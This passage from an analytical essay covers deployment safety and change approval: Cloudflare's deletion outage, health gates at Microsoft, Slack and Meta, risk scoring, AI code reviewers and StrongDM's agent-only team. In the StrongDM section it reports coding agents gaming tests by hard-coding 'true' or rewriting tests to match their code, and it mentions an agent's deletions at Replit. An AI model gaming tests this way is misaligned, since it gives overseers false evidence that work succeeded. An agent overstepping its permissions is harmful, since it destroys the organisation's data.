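| 18:13 | Engineers begin to investigate failures on a Cloudflare website |
| 18:46 | An engineer finds the task and stops it |
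| 19:19 | Cloudflare tells customers how to restore their own blocks |
| About 20:20 | About 800 blocks are back |
| 23:03 | Engineers restore the last of the other 300 |

The task withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 customer blocks in 50 minutes. At that rate, it would have withdrawn all of them in a little over three hours. The outage lasted just over five hours by this timeline, although Tuber and Trumic give the total as six hours and seven minutes.

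People had reviewed the code, but according to Tuber and Trumic, review and testing concentrated on the steps a customer would take, and the code passed both. No test covered the task acting on its own, and the test data were not realistic enough to expose the problem. The fault lay in how two programs interpreted one flag, much like the cross-system failures that Tang and colleagues studied. A health gate on the software release would probably have missed the fault too, because the release finished ten minutes before the task first ran. As in November, the harm came from the new code's effects on live data, which were not rolled out in stages.

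An employee who removes addresses by hand normally handles one customer's request at a time, so a mistake might disconnect one customer. The employee would surely also have stopped on seeing a list of every customer. The manual step therefore limited the speed and number of deletions, although nobody had designed it to. Its replacement had neither limit. If customers had asked for five removals that day, a rule that stopped the task at 50 would have reduced the damage by more than 95%. Cloudflare now plans a similar control to stop address changes that are too fast or too broad.

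Cloudflare has not published how often staff made mistakes with the manual process, so one bad outage can't show whether keeping it would have been safer over the years. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, points out that any clean-up is dangerous because people can rarely be certain that something is no longer in use, but that never cleaning up is also risky.

The order of the work is easier to criticise, because Cloudflare released the task while it was still building better checks and a quick way to restore the address database. Safety work does take time, which is why Hochstein regards such gaps as unavoidable, but Cloudflare could have delayed the task or had it only list what it would delete for the first few weeks. The first list would have contained every customer's addresses, and anyone who looked at it would have seen the mistake.

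The repair also depended on people. An engineer identified the task and stopped it, and others rebuilt the deleted records and sent them to every machine on the network. Hochstein wonders whether they had tools for this or had to improvise. A company that automates a routine step still needs staff who understand it well enough to repair it.

### Measured results at Microsoft, Slack and Meta

The most detailed detection figures come from Gandalf, which Microsoft used to check rollouts in its Azure cloud in 2018. Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day, so when a machine failed, any of several recent changes might have been responsible. Li and colleagues describe how Gandalf counts each fault as a vote against every component that reached the machine shortly before it, and as evidence in favour of any that arrived only afterwards. Gandalf then checks how many of the affected machines had received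 the suspect component. A fast analysis covers the hour before and after a deployment and takes about five minutes, while a slower one covers 30 days and takes about three hours.

Over eight months, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that run customers' software, and 92.4% of its alarms about those updates were correct. Li and colleagues report 100% recall, the share of real faults it caught, because no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage. Any smaller faults it missed would not affect that figure.

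For the services that manage those machines, Gandalf raised 39 alarms in more than 1,200 regional deployments. Two alarms were false, and Gandalf missed two real faults, one because logs were incomplete and the other because the faulty program reported only a vague timeout error. Li and colleagues give the recall as 99.8%, but by the usual definition it would be about 95%, since Gandalf caught 37 of 39 real faults. The 99.8% figure is close to the share of approved deployments that were sound.

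People could override Gandalf. In one case, a team insisted from experience that certain errors were unrelated to its update, and the release manager had the stop lifted. Gandalf stopped the update again in the next group of regions. The team then investigated and found that its update had caused the errors. Letting people lift a stop adds another human approval, though this approver has evidence from live systems as well as a diff.

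*Deploy Safety*, from the workplace messaging company Slack, reports that the company's own changes triggered 73% of the incidents that affected customers. Slack set out to detect and repair bad deployments automatically within ten minutes, before they reached 10% of its machines. Hours of customer impact fell by 90% between the worst quarter, February to April 2024, and January 2025.

The 90% figure overstates what the controls achieved. Slack measured from its worst quarter, and some improvement after an unusually bad quarter is likely even without new controls. It was also running many projects at once. Impact fell even in the programme's first quarter, when the team had done little more than tell engineers about the programme. The timing still suggests that automation helped. During the worst quarter, Slack had automatic alerts for its main system but relied on people to reverse changes.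 The sharp fall came after it introduced automatic reversal.

KL and colleagues report that the false positive rate of Meta's health checks fell from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. Two senior engineers checked 500 random failures and found that the reported rate was only slightly too low. False alarms matter because engineers start to ignore a check that is often wrong, or ask to delete it. But a low false positive rate doesn't show how many faults the checks catch, since a check that never fires has no false alarms either. Meta doesn't publish an overall figure for the faults its checks miss, and says only that the system prevents "a significant number" of incidents a year.

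Engineers at each company evaluated their own system, and none compared similar changes with and without it. The results make it very likely that these controls stop many faulty changes, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how many outages another company would avoid.

### Faults that get past the gate

Latent faults are the hardest for a gate to catch. Even Gandalf's 30-day window would have closed long before Microsoft's dormant fault caused the Microsoft 365 outage. A much longer window would have limited benefit, because at 300 rollouts a day, about 9,000 more changes would start each month. Li and colleagues describe an update that deleted an important folder without causing immediate trouble. When a customer's later update tried to use the folder and failed, Gandalf wrongly identified the later update as the cause.

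Health gates also miss harm that they don't measure. In January 2026 Cloudflare released a change to 1.1.1.1, its free service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. The change saved memory, but it sometimes put the parts of an answer in a different order. Most programs were unaffected, but some, including a standard component of Linux, read the answer from top to bottom and treated it as empty, and three models of Cisco network switch restarted repeatedly. According to *What came first* (Neuteboom, 2026), the release began at 23:48 UTC on 7 January and had reached 90% of servers by 17:40 the next day. Cloudflare declared an incident 39 minutes later, and the reversal then took about an hour and a half.

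Nearly 18 hours of gradual release evidently didn't expose the fault. Neuteboom doesn't say what the gate measured, but the failures happened on other people's machines. 1.1.1.1 was still answering queries, so its error rate may well have looked normal to Cloudflare. A gate could have caught the fault only by measuring from outside, such as with a test that looked up websites using common programs.

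The same problem exists within a company when a change to one service harms another. Meta analyses which services tend to fail together and runs the checks for both when either changes. Its checks also become outdated as services change, because their owners have moved on to other work, so a check that worked last year may now measure the wrong thing.

Reversing a change can restore an old program or setting, but it cannot by itself bring back deleted data. In February, customers whose addresses Cloudflare had only withdrawn could restore them by switching them on again. The last customers whose records it had deleted had to wait more than four hours after the deletions stopped. A safer design marks data as deleted but keeps it for some days, so a mistaken deletion is as easy to undo as a changed setting. Cloudflare plans to take snapshots of its address data and release them gradually, which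 would let it return to an earlier version almost immediately.

Each stage of a release makes some machines wait longer for an urgent security fix. Suppose a company releases a fix to 1% of its machines, then 10%, 50% and 100%, with an hour between stages. The average machine waits about 2.4 hours. With ten minutes between stages, it waits about 24 minutes. The shorter release would miss faults that take longer to appear, but it would probably catch crashes like those at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, which began almost as soon as the changes arrived. So when a fix is urgent, it is usually better to shorten the stages than to skip them.

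Microsoft made a similar compromise in 2018, when it had to protect millions of machines from two serious processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre. Li and colleagues report that Microsoft tuned Gandalf to miss as few problems as possible and accepted more false alarms, because it had enough engineers to investigate every alarm. A small company, or one with dozens of urgent fixes in the same week, may not have enough engineers to do this.

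### When automatic recovery spreads the failure

Automatic recovery can turn a small fault into a large outage. For example, if ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and 850 arrive each second, each server receives 85. If one server fails, a traffic manager sends its share to the other nine, which receive about 94 each. If a second fails, the remaining eight receive about 106 each, more than they can handle. They slow down, the traffic manager treats them as failed and removes them one by one, and each removal increases the load on the rest. The gateways in the Microsoft 365 outage failed in roughly this way.

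Repeated requests add to the load. If every failed request leads to three more attempts, 850 requests a second can become 3,400. That could overwhelm the servers even after the original fault has gone and all ten are working again. Restarting everything at once can also cause an overload. In June 2025, Google's programs overloaded a database as they restarted.

Recovery systems therefore need their own limits. A traffic manager can stop removing servers once it has removed a certain share, on the assumption that so many are unlikely to have failed independently. Servers can refuse requests beyond their capacity so that at least some customers get an answer. Programs can wait a random time before retrying, which spreads out the load.

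Brahmbhatt and colleagues explain that Cloudflare uses some of these methods to protect its monitoring system from the health gate's queries. A program adds random delays to the queries and raises the number that can run at once by one after each success. When failures pass a set level, it cuts that number in proportion to the failure rate. The same approach would suit servers returning after an outage, which could accept a little more traffic after handling each increase.

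These limits can also be too weak in a real emergency. Microsoft says its existing controls on requests and load did not protect critical processing well enough in the incident that cut off Azure's gateways. A company can find such weaknesses earlier by overloading a test system and checking whether it recovers without help.

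## Ways of changing the approval step itself

Release controls work poorly against latent faults, deletions and unmeasured harm, so the quality of approval still matters. Organisations have tried adding reviewers, sorting changes by risk, automating review, showing approvers a change's likely effects, and limiting how much they have to approve.

### More reviewers, or more senior ones

After the outages at its online shop in March 2026, Amazon reportedly put about 335 critical systems under stricter rules for 90 days. Each change needed two reviewers and documentation, and automated tools checked it against the company's engineering rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the shop's systems, told staff that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to deployments in the most critical parts of the shop, according to internal documents that CNBC obtained and Roytburg cites.

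Amazon and the Financial Times disagree over whether the company also singled out AI-assisted changes. The newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on such changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon told Fortune it has no such requirement, and Amazon's public statement calls such reports false. A reposted copy of the newspaper's article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, attributes the requirement to Treadwell's briefing note but paraphrases the note instead of quoting it. The note may have described a plan that Amazon dropped, or the newspaper may have misread it. The denial is also compatible with the 90-day rules. If those rules covered every change to a critical system, whether or not AI helped write it, AI-assisted changes would have faced stricter approval without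 any rule about AI.

A senior engineer is more likely to remember the deployed state and to have seen similar changes fail. A second reviewer may also notice what the first overlooked, but two people who read the same diff are not fully independent checks. Suppose 60 of every 100 harmful changes contain a fault that is visible in the diff, and the other 40 depend on the deployed state. One reviewer catches two thirds of the visible faults, or 40. If a second reviewer reads the same diff and catches two thirds of the remaining 20, that adds about 13, and more readers cannot raise the total above 60. If the second reviewer is instead someone who operates the affected database and catches half of the faults that depend on the deployed state, that adds 20.

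Even the figure of 13 is optimistic, because faults that one person missed are probably harder to see, and someone who knows that a colleague has already approved a change may read it less carefully.

Amazon has not published failure rates for the 335 systems, but Meta has tested an extra reviewer in a randomized trial. The trial, described by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, covered 15,794 changes that a risk model had ranked among the riskiest 5%. Software assigned an additional reviewer to about half of them. Change authors who tried to merge without resolving the risk saw a warning, which they could dismiss by giving a reason.

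When the software added a reviewer, people wrote 6% more comments and authors abandoned 13% more changes, but rejections did not change measurably. Reviewers' active reading time rose by only about 1%, so many of the added reviewers may have barely looked, or the other reviewers may have read less.

The final version fell below the high-risk threshold 9.6% more often, but the score came from the risk model itself. An author could lower it by removing whatever had raised it, without making the change safer. Paraspatki and colleagues do not report whether incidents fell, and they excluded configuration changes, which have caused many of Meta's incidents. Authors could also clear the warning by adding a plan for safe reversal, such as a switch that turns a feature on gradually, which may do more good than another reading of the diff.

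Engineers complained that the software often chose reviewers who lacked the relevant background. In a second trial, a new version gave more weight to reviewers' experience with the files and with the author's work. The people it chose commented about 10% more, but the changes' final risk scores did not improve measurably.

### Sorting changes by risk

The risk model in these trials, Diff Risk Score, is a language model that Meta fine-tuned on past changes labelled by whether they had caused an incident. It uses a new change's code, title, summary and test plan to estimate the chance that the change will cause an incident. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* gives an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents.

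Sorting changes by risk lets reviewers spend more time on the ones most likely to be harmful. Suppose 10,000 changes include ten harmful ones, and reviewers have 20 minutes for each change. If every 20 minutes of review halves the number of harmful changes missed, they miss five. A score as good as the one in Meta's example would flag 1,000 changes, including six of the harmful ones. Reviewers could then spend 110 minutes on each flagged change and 10 minutes on each of the others. The total time would be the same, but they would miss about three harmful changes (0.1 of the six flagged and 2.8 of the other four). If they stopped reviewing unflagged changes, they would miss four, so in this example sorting works best when low-risk changes still get a short review.

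Meta merges some low-risk changes without human review, using a system called RADAR. Many of these changes come from an AI agent that follows a runbook, a standard set of instructions for one kind of edit. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no incidents in the previous 60 days and engineers seldom reverted or rejected them. Each change must also have a low enough risk score, and an AI reviewer must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that it contains only safe kinds of edit, such as removing unused code. Approved changes wait for a set time before merging so that a person can still reject them.

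RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 when Meta's researchers described it. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and engineers reverted them a third as often. But RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so their incident rate would be low whoever reviewed them. To find out whether skipping human review is safe, Meta would have to send a random share of the qualifying changes to people and compare the results. The low rate suggests that the selection works and that these changes contain few serious faults for human reviewers to find.

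A risk model can learn only from incidents that somebody has traced to a change. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Amazon's Prime Video, started with 377 reports of incidents caused by changes and ended with 149 changes that the researchers could link to an incident with high confidence. The number was this small even though about 5% of changes to Prime Video's live systems led to a reported incident. If investigators blame an old weakness rather than the harmless-looking change that exposed it, a model trained on their reports will learn to ignore such changes.

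The shop's new connection limit could get a low score for the same reason. Engineers often raise limits, usually without harm, and the text the model would read did not include the facts that made this change dangerous. A model could do better if its inputs included the number of servers affected and the capacity of the systems they share.

### Cloudflare's rules and AI reviewers

Cloudflare has turned its engineering standards into a set of rules, the Codex, which AI reviewers apply to each proposed change. Reimann, in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*, describes the process:

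1. An employee proposes a standard. After several rounds of comments, the person responsible for that subject approves it.
2. An AI agent extracts the individual requirements and marks each one "SHOULD" or "MUST".
3. The AI reviewer looks for breaches in new changes. At first it only comments on them, which gives teams time to adapt.
4. Cloudflare can later promote the standard to "enforced". If a change then breaches a "MUST" requirement, the reviewer withholds its approval or blocks the merge.

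Cloudflare also requires people to review flagged changes manually, so the Codex helps determine which changes they examine more closely. Reviewers can then judge whether the rule behind a flag makes sense in that case.

The reviewer's attraction is consistency, since Cloudflare has more than 60 of these standards and no person could check all of them on every change. In 2026 the reviewer flagged close to 230,000 breaches and withheld approval over almost 16,000 of them, about 7%. These figures don't show how many outages the rules prevented. One rule, for example, requires engineers to document an interface in a standard format, which is useful but rarely urgent. Reimann also doesn't report how often the reviewer was wrong.

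Cloudflare has begun to provide linters for rules that a program can check exactly. A linter is a simple tool that searches code for forbidden patterns. It takes milliseconds and returns the same result every time, so it suits a rule such as the ban on `.unwrap()`. An AI reviewer is more useful for a rule that requires judgement, such as one that a service must properly check the data it receives.

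The Codex is one part of a broader review. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven AI agents that each look for one kind of problem, such as security flaws or slow code. Another agent removes duplicates and doubtful findings, then decides whether to approve. Cloudflare favours approval, so a single warning does not block a change. In 30 days the system reviewed 48,095 merge requests. A typical review took less than four minutes and cost about a dollar.

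Engineers can force an approval by writing "break glass", and did so for only 0.6% of the requests. This could mean that the system seldom blocks a good change, or that it seldom blocks anything.

Cloudflare says AI reviewers cannot yet replace people. They often lack information about why engineers designed a system a certain way, and they can miss faults that depend on the timing of events. They can detect a change to an interface but cannot confirm that every program using it has changed too.

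They also give small changes less attention. A change of ten lines or fewer normally gets one general reviewer and a cheaper coordinating agent, while a change of more than 100 lines gets the full set. The shop's one-line edit would be in the smallest class unless its file appeared to concern security. Line count predicts review time reasonably well but is a poor guide to how many customers a mistake could affect.

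### Merging without human review

StrongDM, whose software controls access to other systems, went further in July 2025 by setting up a team of three with the rule that people may neither write nor review code. McCarthy, StrongDM's chief technology officer and a member of the team, explains how this works in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026).

The team first relied on ordinary tests, but the agents found ways to pass them without writing working code. An agent could pass a narrow test by making a function always return "true", or rewrite the test to match its code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user wants to achieve from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. A language model judges the results, and the team measures the share of attempts that would probably satisfy the user.

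The agents also built working copies of six services that the software depends on, including Slack and Google Drive. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies and simulate failures that would be too dangerous to cause in the real services.

The argument for this method is that running software reveals effects that reading it does not. A reviewer reading a change from 50 to 100 connections learns very little. With that change, a realistic copy of the shop, with 400 servers and the database's actual limit, would fail under evening load. If people miss many faults even when everything they need is on the screen, the time they spend reading might be better spent building such tests.

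In SE Radio's *Marc Brooker on Spec-Driven AI Dev* (2026), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, wants engineers to write explicit specifications from which tools can generate code and tests. Some of the tests would be property-based tests, which state a rule and try many inputs to find one that breaks it. A useful rule for the shop would be that the servers can never request more connections than the database accepts. A test of that rule would have failed at once, but someone would have had to think of the rule first.

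StrongDM offers little evidence that its method is safe. McCarthy does not say how many faults reached customers, or compare the team's software with reviewed software. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes a visit to the team in October 2025. Willison, a software developer, was impressed by the copied services but worried about the cost. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, which Willison puts at about $20,000 a month.

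A more serious objection is that the AI author and the AI reviewer may share blind spots. An agent might misread a storage service's documentation and assume that file sizes are never negative. Another agent that builds the copy of the service from the same documentation may make the same assumption. The scenarios would then pass, but the software would fail when the real service reported a size of −1, as happened between HDFS and Spark. Hiding the scenarios from the author prevents cheating but doesn't prevent this kind of mistake.

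StrongDM partly addresses this by testing its copies with widely used programs that outsiders wrote for the real services. Using models from different companies might also help, but those models are trained on much of the same public text. An organisation could measure the problem by planting some faults made by people and others made by its own AI author, then comparing how many of each the AI reviewer finds.

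Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the practice upsets the way we assign responsibility for software, and that regulation is not ready for it. StrongDM could reply that it is responsible for its product however it makes it. But a customer's investigator would find no one at the company who had read the faulty code, and would have to ask who chose the scenarios. A company that merges code without human review can still require a person to approve its release, and that person would be responsible for the timing and the rollback plan.

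### Showing what a change would do

Approvers can also see predictions of a change's effects. A simple version appears in All Things Distributed's *A return to two-pizza culture* (2026), which describes an Amazon team that attached a video of the working product to every code review. This suits a change to a screen or a button. For infrastructure, there are three common methods:

| Method | How it works | What it could show the shop's reviewer | What it omits |
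|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | A program lists the actions it would take without taking them | The new limit would go to 400 servers | The consequences of those actions |
| Infrastructure plan | A tool such as Terraform compares the requested setup with its record of what exists, then lists what it would create, change or delete | One setting would change, and nothing would be deleted | Load, and resources missing from the record |
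| Traffic replay | Engineers send copies of recorded requests to the new version and compare its answers with the old one's | Database errors, if the test had enough servers and the real connection limit | New kinds of request, and how customers react to errors |

Dry runs and plans are best at exposing actions that nobody intended, such as the deletions at DataTalks.Club and by Cloudflare's clean-up task. They would have helped little in the shop, where everyone intended the action and the harm came from its consequences. Even so, the reviewer might have seen the figure of 400 servers and thought to multiply it by 100.

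The approver still has to read the list, and a busy person may miss one deletion among 3,000 harmless edits. A good display would put deletions first and compare totals with what the author expected, for example "5 removals expected, 4,306 found". The situation can also change between the prediction and the deployment. Terraform can save a plan and later carry out only that plan, so an organisation can tie the approval to the exact list the approver saw.

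Replaying recorded traffic is the closest engineers can come to testing a change against the deployed state, but it takes a lot of resources and is incomplete. For example, if engineers replay yesterday's orders, they must avoid charging customers again, so they replace the payment service with a stand-in. The test then misses any fault in the connection to the real payment service.

The evidence for these methods is indirect. The success of Sun and colleagues' adapted tests suggests that useful predictions are often possible before deployment. The experiment with the two versions of the shop would measure how much seeing such predictions improves people's decisions. An approver might trust a prediction that shows no problems too much and stop asking what it leaves out.

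### Fewer or smaller changes

An organisation can instead reduce the amount that people have to approve. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, the average pull request grew only slightly after AI agents arrived. But *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* reports that, in one year, significant lines per human-merged change rose by 106% and changes per developer rose by 51%. Each developer was therefore producing roughly three times as much code (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1).

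Baum and colleagues found that smaller changes are easier to review. An AI agent that can write 500 lines in one request can also split them across five, so a size limit adds little work for the agent. But a reviewer who sees one part at a time could miss a fault in how the five parts fit together.

Limits on the number of changes mainly stop automated tools from flooding reviewers. Meta caps each runbook at between 10 and 2,000 changes a day, with higher limits for runbooks with good safety records. A cap also limits how many times a bad instruction can repeat a mistake before somebody notices.

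If an organisation limits only the number of changes, people will put more into each one. A team that wants to make 48 changes a day but may submit only 24 can combine them in pairs, so reviewers face the same amount of code in larger pieces. Limiting both number and size avoids this, but then half the team's work has to wait, including fixes for faults that are already hurting customers.

The extreme version is a code freeze, in which a company stops merging changes during an important period. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) reports that a large technology company used to freeze code around the holidays. Freezes lowered risk but made developers less productive, and the company now blocks changes according to their risk. Meta credits Diff Risk Score with helping it end major code freezes.

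A freeze can help even if it prevents no faults, because it moves them to a time when they do less harm. But the waiting changes have to go out eventually. A team that makes 16 changes a day will have 160 waiting after a freeze of ten working days. If it releases them all the next morning, anyone investigating a failure has ten times as many changes to check as usual. The team would do better to spread them over several weeks.

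Urgent fixes should skip the queue but still go through the checks. Managers who want to limit the volume of changes also have to avoid rewarding it. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) includes a memo to Amazon's engineers that describes counts of code changes and reviews as deeply flawed measures and advises against using them as targets. According to the memo, these measures do correlate with useful results, so managers may find them hard to give up.

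### A worldwide firewall rule

Suppose a company filters traffic for 20,000 websites. Researchers announce a serious flaw in a program that many of these sites use, and attackers begin to exploit it by sending requests that contain an unusual sequence of characters. The company's AI agent proposes a firewall rule that would block every request containing that sequence on all 20,000 websites.

Before anyone is asked to approve the rule, machines check it:

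1. A test confirms that the rule is valid, stops known examples of the attack and runs quickly enough not to slow the servers.
2. A replay of the previous day's traffic shows that the rule would have blocked 12,000 of 600 million requests.
3. The deployment tool runs the rule on 1% of servers in "log only" mode, which counts matching requests but lets them through. This is also a change to live systems, because the servers have to load the rule, so a health gate watches it.

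The rule would have blocked only 0.002% of all requests, but these included 2,600 ordinary posts on a forum where programmers share code, or 13% of the forum's 20,000 posts that day. The display should list the worst-affected sites first, because the overall average hides them.

The approver, who is not the person who instructed the agent, must now choose whether to exempt the forum, which would keep it working but might leave it open to attack, or block the posts, which would protect it but anger its users. The approver could also ask the agent for a narrower rule, but that would take time while attacks continue on other sites. The approver can't tell from the traffic data which option is best, but might find out by calling the forum's owner. Suppose the owner says the forum doesn't use the vulnerable program. The approver then exempts the forum and chooses a staged release with ten minutes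 between stages.

The approval covers this version of the rule, its exemption and the release plan, and it expires after two hours. If the agent edits any of them, the deployment tool requires a new approval. During the release, the health gate stops the rollout if errors rise, if servers slow down or if the rule blocks far more requests on any site than the replay predicted. It then removes the rule without waiting for permission, since waiting would prolong the harm. Because removal also reopens the sites to attack, the tool alerts the approver immediately.

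Some actions always need explicit permission from a person:

- releasing the rule everywhere at once or skipping a stage
- restarting a release that the health gate has stopped
- applying the rule to sites or requests that the approval did not cover
- turning off another security rule
- changing the agent's access or the list of people who may approve
- deleting data that the company cannot restore

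The deployment tools have to enforce this list. The Replit deletion showed that instructing the agent is not enough. In the firewall example, the agent's credentials allow it to propose rules and request log-only tests, but not to block traffic or change its own access.

The rule could still have a fault that the replay and the staged release missed, such as blocking a tax form that nobody submits until April. The company therefore schedules a review in 30 days, when a person can decide whether to remove the rule. Most sites may have installed a proper fix by then.
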